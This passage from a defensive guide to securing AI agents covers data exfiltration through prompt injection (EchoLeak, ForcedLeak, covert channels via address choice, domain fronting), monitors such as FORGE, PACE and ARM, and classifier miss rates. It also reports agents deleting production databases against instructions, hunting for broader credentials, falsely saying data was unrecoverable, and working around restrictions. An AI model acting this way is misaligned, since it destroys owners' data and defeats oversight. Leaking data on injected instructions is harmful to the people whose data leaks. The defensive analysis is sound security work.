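The first two steps prevent mistakes similar to those caused by comparing file paths as text. A host that looked for `courier.example` anywhere in the address would accept `https://shop.example/courier.example`, a page on a different site. It would also accept the domain `courier.example.shop.example`, which belongs to whoever owns `shop.example`, because the end of a domain name determines its owner. Checking only the last characters would let in `mycourier.example`. A wildcard such as `*.courier.example` avoids these errors but covers every name under the courier's domain, including any that the courier has handed to another company.

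The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because looking up a domain name can leak data. The query normally goes to a name server that the domain's owner controls. If the model puts a phone number in the domain name, the owner may receive the number even though the host then refuses to connect. Lan and colleagues did not test this kind of leak.

Step 4 is necessary because the agent often runs inside the firm's network, where it can reach machines that outsiders can't. An attack in which an outsider gets a server to make such requests is called server-side request forgery. The owner of a permitted domain can change its DNS record to point to an internal machine, even between the check and the connection. Step 5 closes this gap, much as reading from an already opened file does for file paths.

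Redirects can bypass a check that covers only the first domain. OpenAI points out that a link can start on a trusted site and immediately forward the visitor elsewhere. Many programming libraries follow redirects automatically, so a developer who wants to check each one has to switch that behaviour off.

### One tool or all network traffic

These checks protect only the tool that performs them. Conversely, Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the web tool or MCP servers, so its list of permitted domains limits only shell commands, as Anthropic points out.

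According to Anthropic, commands inside the sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy outside it. The proxy checks each domain, so a script can't avoid the check by using a different program.

A proxy can usually check less of each request than the tool can. Encryption hides the path and parameters, so the proxy can check only the domain unless it decrypts the traffic. The kitchen-equipment firm could therefore restrict the whole address with a rule in `http_get` and use a proxy to stop everything else on the machine from contacting unlisted domains.

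Some requests come from outside the agent's machine. If the agent's reply contains an image, the reader's browser may fetch it. Chat services such as Telegram and Slack can fetch a preview of any link in a message, so according to the security firm PromptArmor, data can leave as soon as the agent replies, before anyone clicks. In May 2026, Willison described a similar fault in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without approval, and when the user opened such an email, images in it could send data to an outside server.

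The host can deal with these routes by removing unlisted links and images from the agent's replies and emails. It also has to check tools that make requests indirectly. In September 2025, a researcher showed that the search tool in Notion's agent accepted full URLs as queries, so the agent could send data out through a search.

### How much data can leave

If the agent may make at most n requests, and each URL has room for c characters chosen by the model, at most nc characters can leak. With 25 requests and 2,000 characters in each, that is 50,000 characters, enough for the names and email addresses of 1,250 customers at 40 characters per customer.

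An agent can leak much less data per request if it can only choose from a list of complete addresses, but its choice of address can still convey a message. With N addresses, each choice reveals at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. An attacker could assign one address to each letter and digit, 36 in all. Each request would then convey one character, or about 5.2 bits, and 25 requests would convey about 129 bits. The number and timing of the requests could reveal a little more.

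*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack on an early version of ChatGPT's browsing feature. The attack leaked one character with each address ChatGPT opened. Because ChatGPT could open only ten addresses per prompt, the attack could extract only ten characters per prompt.

The table compares three kinds of secret. Its last column assumes one character per request for the customer list.

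| Secret | Size | Requests with 2,000 free characters | Requests with 36 fixed addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code | 20 bits | 1 | 4 |
| Random access key | 128 bits | 1 | 25 |
| Names and email addresses of 25,000 customers | 1,000,000 characters | 500 | 1,000,000 |

At 25 requests an hour, leaking the customer list would take 20 hours through free text and more than four and a half years through fixed addresses, so the owner would have time to notice. The access key would leak within the first hour either way, and the login code would need only four requests even through fixed addresses. A tighter size limit also slows large leaks more than small ones. If the owner cut the free text from 2,000 characters to 20, the customer list would need 50,000 requests instead of 500, but the login code would still fit in one.

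A size limit on each request also fails to stop a secret that the agent sends in pieces. Lan and colleagues tested attacks that split a secret into four fragments, each short enough to resemble ordinary traffic. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when it sent the secret whole. But a filter that looks for complete keys would not recognise the fragments. The host should therefore count free characters over the whole session.

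An attacker sometimes needs only one bit, such as whether a particular customer has an unpaid invoice. Microsoft notes that an agent can reveal a single bit by calling or not calling a tool, if the attacker can observe the effect. A refusal can also reveal information. Chinaei gives the example of an agent that tries to read a protected file, infers from the refusal that the file exists, and reports this in an email that the host allows.

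The surest way to reduce the leak is to stop the model from choosing the address. The support agent needs the web mainly to track parcels, so the firm could replace `http_get` with a tool called `track_parcel` that takes no arguments. The host would take the parcel number from the open enquiry and build the courier's address. The model could then decide only whether to make the request.

### A permitted domain is not a permitted recipient

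An allowlist limits which servers can receive a request, but who can read the data afterwards depends on what the receiving server does with it and who owns the domain.

**A service that forwards requests.** Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, the security group Aim Labs found that if Copilot used an outsider's email to answer a question, instructions in that email could make it add an image whose URL contained private data. The employee's browser would load the image without a click.

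The browser was supposed to load images only from listed domains, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The browser contacted this permitted Microsoft server, which passed the data to the attacker's server. Checking for redirects in the browser would not have helped, because the Teams service made the second request itself. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

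Salesforce's Agentforce had a similar flaw, called ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma reported in July 2025. An outsider could put instructions in a public sales enquiry form, and an agent would read them when an employee later asked about the enquiry. Here too, an image could send out customer data. According to The Hacker News (2025), one domain on the allowlist had once been related to Salesforce, but its registration had lapsed and anyone could buy it for about $5.

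Noma's researchers bought the domain and received the test data there. The address would have passed every step of the check above, because the domain still matched the list and only its owner had changed. Salesforce bought the domain back and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses on its agents' output. Whoever maintains such a list has to check periodically that every domain still belongs to the same organisation.

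Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, limits outgoing requests by default to certain domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. According to Willison, PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that an injected instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to that API with the attacker's credential, which placed the files in the attacker's account.

A gateway can prevent this by attaching the firm's own credential to every request and rejecting any credential that the agent supplies. Uploads would then always go to the firm's account. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so it takes more work to set up than a list of domains.

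Allowing an agent to reach a popular site can let it leak data, because anyone can open an account on many of these sites. Docker, whose software runs agents in isolated environments, warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` also allows all the content its users publish, which an agent could use to leak data. According to Willison, the default allowlist in Google's Antigravity code editor in November 2025 included a site where anyone could create an address and read every request sent to it.

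A filter can also be wrong about which site a request reaches. Many sites share a delivery network, and a technique called domain fronting makes a connection to one site look like a connection to another. In documentation from October 2025, Anthropic warned that this could sometimes get past its network filter, which checked domains but did not inspect the traffic. Docker gives the same warning about its own filter. Both companies let the owner decide which domains to trust.

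### Checking exact addresses

OpenAI has moved from checking domains to checking full URLs. When ChatGPT is about to fetch a URL automatically, the system checks whether OpenAI's crawler, which records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact URL. If so, ChatGPT may fetch the page; otherwise, the system has the agent try another site or warns the user.

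An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. If an injected instruction makes the model add a customer's phone number to an address, the resulting address will almost certainly be new, so the check will catch it even on a respectable domain. The check would probably also have caught the images in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, because their addresses contained fresh private data.

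The attacker can still leak data through the choice between existing addresses. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, notes that a larger website or blog probably has 36 recorded pages already, enough for one per letter and digit. With 1,024 pages, each request would convey ten bits by the formula above, so a six-digit code would need only two requests.

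The blog suggests that the host keep a copy of each page for a while, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. With 36 addresses and 25 requests, a ban on repeat visits would lower the maximum leak only from about 129 bits to 113 if the attacker could see the order of the visits. The ban would make almost no difference to an attacker who had thousands of pages. If requests to the 36 addresses arrived in an unpredictable order, the ban would lower the maximum to 36 bits, because each page could reveal only whether the agent had visited it.

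A check also has to cover every version of a product. In 2023, the blog's author first reported to OpenAI that data could leak through images, and OpenAI introduced its first address check that December. The author later found ways around the check and discovered that the macOS and iOS apps did not use it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

Anthropic similarly restricted the page-fetching tool in its Claude chat service. The tool could open addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, but not addresses the model had composed. It could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul used this exception to get Claude to reveal a user's name, city and employer through the sequence of links it chose. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. An attacker might still get a few bits of data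 from which search results Claude opens, but would find it harder to control which results appear.

### Asking the user, or closing the connection

When OpenAI's system can't verify an address, it may ask the user. In some cases, OpenAI shows the user the exact information the agent is about to send to a third party, which gives the user something more concrete to judge than whether to trust a domain. But OpenAI also warns that people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through them.

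A study Anthropic published in August 2026 supports this concern. Researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it, according to Willison. A leak disguised as an ordinary web address would probably be harder to spot.

Salesforce's newer agent, Agentforce Coworker, removes web addresses from its output by default. An administrator can add exceptions, and Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives the example of `docs.google.com`, where anyone can create a document. Opening a link to that site sends the link's address to Google, not to the people who write documents there. The exception becomes dangerous if the agent can also write to a document that an outsider can read.

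The strictest option is to block most internet access. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available for ChatGPT in June 2026, limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, so hostile text in a cached page can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI says the mode is not meant for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. For Codex in the cloud, the owner can turn internet access off, start from an empty allowlist, or use a prepared list of sites that programmers need to download software. Sites that distribute software often accept public uploads, so the owner should usually combine the prepared list with the restriction to read-only methods.

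The kitchen-equipment firm could avoid much of this compromise by dividing the work between two agents. One agent could read suppliers' websites freely, with no access to customers' files. The support agent could keep access to those files but use the web only through `track_parcel`. If a supplier's page contained an injected instruction, the first agent would have no customer data to leak.

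## Destructive actions and why counting calls does not stop them

A destructive action removes or damages the owner's data, whereas a leak leaves it in place. The severity depends on how much data one call can reach and whether anyone can undo the damage. If the support agent deletes one customer record and last night's backup contains a copy, the owner can restore it in a few minutes. If the agent deletes the whole customer table along with the backups, the firm may not recover.

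A useful rate limit must allow at least one call, so the (b + rt)h bound is never less than h, the most harm that one call can do. The best-documented deletion by an agent so far took only one call.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Events then went as follows:

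1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
2. It searched for a credential that Railway would accept and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this credential to add and remove custom web domains.
3. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
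4. The volume contained the live database and its backups, so both disappeared. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the database with all its data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

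Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's credentials could be restricted. Crane says every credential had full powers and nobody could restrict one. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered credentials limited to one workspace, project or environment, but PocketOS's credential covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating credentials did not make the difference obvious. Railway's statement is the better evidence on which types existed.

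A credential limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But Railway's narrower credential types, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a credential works but not which operations it can perform there. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, a production credential might still have allowed the deletion, so Crane's demand for credentials limited by operation is still reasonable.

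Railway also had a 48-hour delay that would have made the deletion reversible, but it applied only to deletions through the dashboard. The API deleted volumes immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee explained this difference to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April. Railway extended the delay to the API after the PocketOS incident.

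The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such explanations after the event, so they are weak evidence of what caused it.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building a web application with an agent from Replit, an online programming platform. He had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database after some queries came back empty, according to Fortune (2025). Console & PC Gaming reports that it dropped the tables and put empty ones in their place. The database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

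This agent did not need to search for a credential because Replit used one database for both development and live data. A session that could change test records could also change real ones, which Lemkin had not realised.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback function that included database changes. Lemkin restored the data himself, but an owner who believed the agent might have given up.

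A credential for a separate development database would have prevented the deletion. Replit introduced this separation within days. Replit says the agent's sessions now connect to the development database and can read live data only through a read-only copy.

Lemkin's freeze existed only in the prompt. Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* argues that a freeze has to apply where the database runs its commands. Bytebase sells a product for this purpose, but the argument is sound. An owner could enforce a freeze by switching the agent to a read-only database account.

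### A wiped mail setup and a surviving message

Ash, one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested, had no tool for deleting emails. A non-owner sent Ash a fictional password by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash looked for other ways and eventually suggested resetting its whole email account. The non-owner agreed, and agreed again when Ash asked a second time.

Ash then wiped the mail setup on its own machine and lost access to its email. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website, because the local reset had not affected the provider's server. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

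Ash asked for confirmation twice, but it asked the non-owner. A host that sent such questions only to the owner would probably have prevented the reset. A tool that moved one email to the trash would also have been safer than no such tool, since Ash used its shell to do something much more drastic.

### Reports of other deletions

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed organisations without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for Cyera, a company that sells data security, gathered 7,246 public records, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. Sixty-five of the incidents they classified were deletions of data or code.

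The figure of 188 is hard to interpret because the article elsewhere uses the same number for cases that involved companies' production systems, and its three categories of incident add up to 218. Halamish and Tokarev also report that PocketOS lost some data permanently, which contradicts Railway. Another security company, Adversa AI, used a narrower definition and found nine cases of coding agents destroying data over fourteen months. In about half of them, the user had switched off the agent's protections.

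The problem persists with newer models. In July 2026, several users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, one developer said it had emptied a live database by running destructive tests, and an investor said it had removed almost all the files on his Mac.

OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when Codex had full access and ran without a sandbox or automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to change the setting for the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

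### Controls that hold when the model is wrong

The table ranks the controls by how little they depend on the model or on a person noticing a mistake in time. The last two columns give the likely effect on each deletion.

| Control | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow credential | Railway refuses, if the credential covers only staging | The database refuses, if the credential covers only test data |
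| 2. Backup that the credential cannot reach | The owner restores a recent copy | The owner restores a recent copy |
| 3. Delayed deletion | The owner cancels the deletion | The owner cancels, if the delay covers dropped tables |
| 4. Limit on the amount deleted per call | Works only if it counts the data inside the volume | Works only if it covers dropped tables |
| 5. No deletion tool | No effect, because the agent could send its own web requests | Little effect if the agent can run database commands |
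| 6. Preview and human approval | Depends on someone recognising the volume | Depends on someone recognising the command |
| 7. Instruction in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

**Narrow credentials.** If the kitchen-equipment firm's database denies the support agent's usual account the right to delete, the host can keep a separate account for deletions and use it only for the owner.

This works only if the agent can't find a broader credential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal incident in which an agent hit a login error and searched settings files for other credentials, similar to the start of the PocketOS deletion. The firm should therefore keep powerful credentials off any machine where the agent can read files. Railway's MCP server uses short-lived credentials and stores none on the user's disk.

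A backup protects against a deletion only if that deletion cannot remove the backup too. A copy in the same volume as the data protects against a mistaken change, but not against deletion of the volume. Automatic copies in several places can also fail if one deletion removes them all. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, with no AI involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that copies in other regions did not help, but a backup with another company saved the data.

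A backup limits the permanent loss to whatever changed since the last copy. If the firm takes 40 orders a day, it can lose at most 40 with a nightly backup, but about 3,600 if the last backup is three months old. The business may also stop working while someone restores the data, as PocketOS's customers found. The owner should practise restoring the data and not rely on the agent to explain what can be recovered.

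**Delayed deletion.** When a customer deletes a volume, Railway waits 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer can cancel until then. A mistaken deletion does little harm if someone notices in time, but 48 hours doesn't cover a weekend. If an agent deleted the firm's archive at 4 p.m. on Friday, the data would disappear at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone came back to work.

A delay of a week would solve that problem but use more storage. The agent's credential must not allow it to shorten the delay or empty the trash. A delay doesn't help when an agent overwrites good data with bad, unless the database keeps the old versions.

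Limiting `delete_records` to one record per call works because records are what the firm wants to protect. The request that deleted PocketOS's data named one volume, so a limit of one volume per call would have allowed it. Dropping a table is also a single operation, and a command that deletes a home folder may name only that folder. To prevent such deletions, the limit has to count what the named object contains, which usually only the service receiving the call can do.

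Leaving out the destructive tool is the first measure to consider for an agent with no shell and no general web tool. If the agent has a shell, the developers of the underlying software have to remove the dangerous command itself.

Prisma's database software used to offer a full database reset when it found unexpected differences, and the user could accept with one key. Version 6.5 removed this offer. Since version 6.15, the software has refused to run its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents. This safeguard works only if the software detects the agent correctly. Prisma's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) attributes such deletions to failures of tools, not of agents.

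**Previews.** Railway's dashboard collects a customer's changes in a list and applies none of them until the customer confirms. Railway's own agent also has to put destructive operations on this list. A preview can reveal that a filter matches four customers instead of one, but this helps only if a person, not the agent, confirms the changes and notices the error.

### What people approve

The request that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume by a long internal number. If Cursor had shown the request to someone for approval, that person would have needed to know that the number belonged to the live database. If the support agent outputs `delete_records(filter="name = Maria Rossi")`, a useful approval screen would show the four matching customers, the date of each one's last order, and the age of the newest backup.

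The host or the database should produce these details, because the model's own summary may repeat its mistake. The approval should also cover those four record numbers, not the filter, in case another Maria Rossi registers before the deletion runs. Crane wants people to type the volume's name or confirm through a separate channel, such as a text message or email, so that an agent can't complete the step itself. Email is a poor choice if the agent can read the owner's mailbox.

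Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude Code presented a whole plan, users rejected 39%. They may read plans more carefully, or they may reject some because they prefer a different design.

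According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Paid testers in the experiment stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than an owner would.

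Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, leaving 110 that got past both.

### How the classifier errs

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward allowing a bad action, and the results because they might contain injected instructions. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding whether to block it.

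The figures below come from different versions of the classifier.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 commands planted in the tester study | 11% | Not measured |
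| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not measured |

The second row is the most relevant to deletions by a well-meaning agent, but its 17% is only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the classifier did not check file edits.

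According to Anthropic, when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. The same mistake could happen if the kitchen-equipment firm's owner asked the support agent to tidy the customer database.

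Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Auto mode does count refusals. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is there to ask. This count can catch an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden, but not one whose first harmful call gets past the classifier.

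Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The tester study suggests that requests for approval should be rare. The firm's owner could let ordinary reads and emails run under fixed rules and review only deletions. The owner would probably pay more attention to each of two requests a week than to the fifty-first in an afternoon, though the study did not test requests that infrequent.

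### MCP's "destructive" label

MCP lets a server label its tools for the host. One label marks a tool as read-only, and another, `destructiveHint`, marks a tool that may delete or overwrite data rather than only add to it. If the server gives no labels, the host should assume that the tool may delete or overwrite data.

A host can use the label to decide when to ask for confirmation, but the label does not block any action. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol specification therefore tells hosts not to trust labels from servers they don't trust. During the original discussion of the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use information that it can't rely on.

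Even accurate labels have gaps. Many servers supply none, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the cautious default. A label also describes the whole tool, so `delete_records` has the same label whether its filter matches one customer or all of them. In the PocketOS incident, the agent sent a web request directly to Railway's API, so no label on an MCP tool would have applied.

The label is most useful when one organisation runs both the server and the host. The kitchen-equipment firm could label its deletion tool as destructive and have the host require the owner's approval for every tool with that label. If a developer later added a second deletion tool and forgot to label it, the default would still trigger approval. But if someone labelled the tool read-only by mistake, only the database's permissions could stop the deletion.

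## Permitted calls that add up to harm

An agent can do harm through a series of calls even when each call passes its own check. Suppose the proprietor of the kitchen-equipment firm asks the agent to read a supplier's new terms and send a reply. For the owner's requests, the path rule permits files in the `suppliers` and `accounts` folders, and the recipient rule permits any supplier in the firm's address book. The agent makes three calls:

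1. `read_file(path="suppliers/terms.txt")`
2. `read_file(path="accounts/purchase-prices.txt")`
3. `send_email(to="sales@supplier.example", body=...)`

The task didn't require the second call. The agent made it because the terms contained an injected instruction to include the prices the firm pays other suppliers. The rules permitted both files and the recipient, so they didn't stop the supplier from getting its competitors' prices. A monitor such as PACT, which checks the source of each argument, would probably let the email through too, because the recipient is correct and the body is allowed to contain text from almost any source.

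A check that receives only the tool's name and arguments can't solve this. The owner might dictate the same email on another day as part of a negotiation. The two calls would be identical, so the check would have to allow both or refuse both. Rate limits and budgets do take earlier calls into account, but only by adding them up, and three calls are unlikely to reach the limit.

### Rules over the history of calls

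*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that applies rules to a record of the whole session. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph, where an arrow from one event to another means the second may depend on the first. Nobody can tell which parts of its input a model used, so FORGE treats each model reply as dependent on every message the model received.

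The owner writes the rules in Datalog, a database query language. The rule against leaks refuses an action *a* when three conditions hold:

deny(*a*) if external(*a*) and untrusted(*a*) and private(*a*).

An event counts as untrusted if it is text from an untrusted source or depends on an untrusted event. The definition of private works the same way. Because each definition refers to itself, a label carries through any number of summaries and intermediate tools. In the supplier example, the labels spread like this:

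| Event | Untrusted | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | No | No |
| Contents of the supplier's terms | Yes | No |
| Contents of the price file | Yes, because the agent opened it after reading the terms | Yes |
| Email to the supplier | Yes | Yes |

FORGE would refuse the email, but the same rule would have allowed a reply sent before the agent opened the price file.

This rule would also stop the support agent's ordinary work. When a customer asks for a lost invoice, the customer's message is untrusted, the invoice is private and the customer is outside the firm. The owner could narrow the rule to refuse an email only if it depends on a file belonging to someone other than the recipient. Even then, an agent that had opened two customers' files in one session could not email either of them, so the host should start a new session for each enquiry.

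Rules over history can also require steps in a particular order. In one demonstration, FORGE let a coding agent publish its code only if a security scan had passed since the latest edit. The rule used the scanner's own output, so the agent could not satisfy it by stating that the scan had passed. The agent wrote a search function with a security flaw that the ordinary tests missed. FORGE blocked publication, the scanner found the flaw, and the agent repaired it. The kitchen-equipment firm could similarly refuse `delete_records` unless a backup had finished since the last change to the records.

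FORGE's rule language has no built-in way to represent time, so a rule such as "at most 20 emails an hour" needs extra bookkeeping. An ordinary rate limiter is simpler for such rules.

### What FORGE blocked and what it cost

Palumbo and colleagues ran their largest security test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. They ran each configuration five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In every row below, the host also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself reduces the number of successful attacks.

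| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the permitted tools from the request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, rules on the source of each action and argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, stricter rules from an earlier system, FIDES | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The FIDES rules block any consequential call once the model has read untrusted text, so two thirds of the ordinary tasks failed. FORGE's rules still permit some of those calls if the user asked for the effect and the target comes from an acceptable source, but they reduced task completion by 21 percentage points. The much simpler list of permitted tools let through about 29 of the 949 attacks instead of about nine, but the agent completed 11 percentage points more of its ordinary tasks.

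AgentDojo counts some attacks as successes even when FORGE blocked the harmful call. Excluding those cases, FORGE's own rules let through only 0.2% of attacks. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

Checking a call takes very little time. With 32 agents running at once on a customer-service benchmark, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured in the agent's program. On AgentDojo, FORGE's own rules raised the median running time by about 6%, but the mean rose by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. Extra model calls after a refusal cause part of such delays.

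FORGE can guarantee compliance only for actions that pass through it, and only with the policy it has. If the owner forgets to mark the price file as private, the supplier still gets the prices.

### PACE: history combined with the user's authority

An agent that has read hostile text may still be doing what the user asked, so *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) combines a check on history with a check on authority. Just before a call runs, the host freezes its arguments and then applies both checks.

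The path check searches a graph of the session for a route from private data or untrusted text to an unsafe effect, and looks for the least disruptive way to cut that route. It can't change calls that have already run, so it usually blocks the new one. The effect check works out what the call would do and compares this with a permission that the host derives from the user's verified request. The permission specifies a purpose, resources, arguments, a budget and an expiry time. Text from the model or a web page can't extend the permission.

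In the strict version of PACE, a call must satisfy both checks. Li and colleagues tested a version in which the effect check can restore a call that the path check has blocked. The owner in the supplier example asked for an email to the supplier, so this version would stop the leak only if the effect check recognised the prices as confidential.

The tests covered eight benchmarks and three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the most successful type of attack worked 48% to 100% of the time without a defence, depending on the model, and 0% to 8.1% with PACE. Across the full benchmarks, the share of work the agents completed fell by at most three percentage points. PACE's weakest result was on InjecAgent, another collection of injected instructions, where it reduced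 the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna from 50.5% to 30.8%.

An automated attacker that adapted to the defence reached its goal in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it. With only 30 cases, the attacker's true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

Li and colleagues also tested the parts separately, using Qwen and a smaller set of cases. The full system in the last row includes a third component, which can repair some calls instead of refusing them.

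| Checks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect check | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check alone blocked attacks on these two benchmarks by blocking nearly everything. Most of the useful protection came from comparing each effect with the user's request, and the experiment did not show that adding the path check made the agent safer. The full system halved completed work on these AgentDyn cases, although Qwen lost only three points on the whole benchmark. Li and colleagues wrote separate policies for each benchmark, so an owner with a new set of tools cannot assume so small a loss.

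The two systems also differ in how they track private data. PACE detects copies and some common encodings, but it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. FORGE's leak rule covers those cases by treating everything the model writes as affected by everything it has read, but this also makes it block more legitimate calls.

### What a refusal reveals

An agent can infer from a refused call that a protected file exists, then report this in a permitted email. Chinaei calls this attack "causality laundering". A record of successful data transfers does not show the connection between the refused call and the email.

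How much a refusal reveals depends on the rule. The support agent's path rule can refuse every path outside the current customer's folder without checking whether the file exists, so a refusal reveals only the rule. A refusal under the quantity rule on `delete_records` also reveals that more than one record matches the filter. One refusal reveals little, but a long series of attempts can reveal which resources exist and which are protected.

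Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each refused call in its graph and links it to the next call the agent makes. ARM refuses any call that has such a link leading to it. In Chinaei's test, ARM blocked all three constructed attacks, one of which relied on a refusal, while a simpler monitor missed all three. Each check took less than a millisecond.

The link depends only on timing, so ARM may refuse a harmless call that happens to follow a refusal. Taken literally, the published algorithm would then record this second refusal and refuse the next call too, and so on, until the agent could do nothing. Applying the rule only to calls that send data out or change something would reduce this problem. ARM can also miss an agent that makes several other calls before it sends the information. Chinaei did not measure how often either mistake occurs.

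An easier precaution is to return the same short reply whether a file is forbidden or missing. Limiting failed attempts would also restrict how much an agent could learn by trial and error.

### Insecure detours after a failure

A refusal or an error can also lead an agent to finish the task in a less secure way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction.

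*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when a protective step fails. The tasks required a backup before a file change, a scan and an authorisation before an upload, or an access check before a database query. Seven models attempted twelve kinds of task in 756 runs. In some runs the researchers made the protective service fail, in others they introduced faults at random, and in the rest everything worked.

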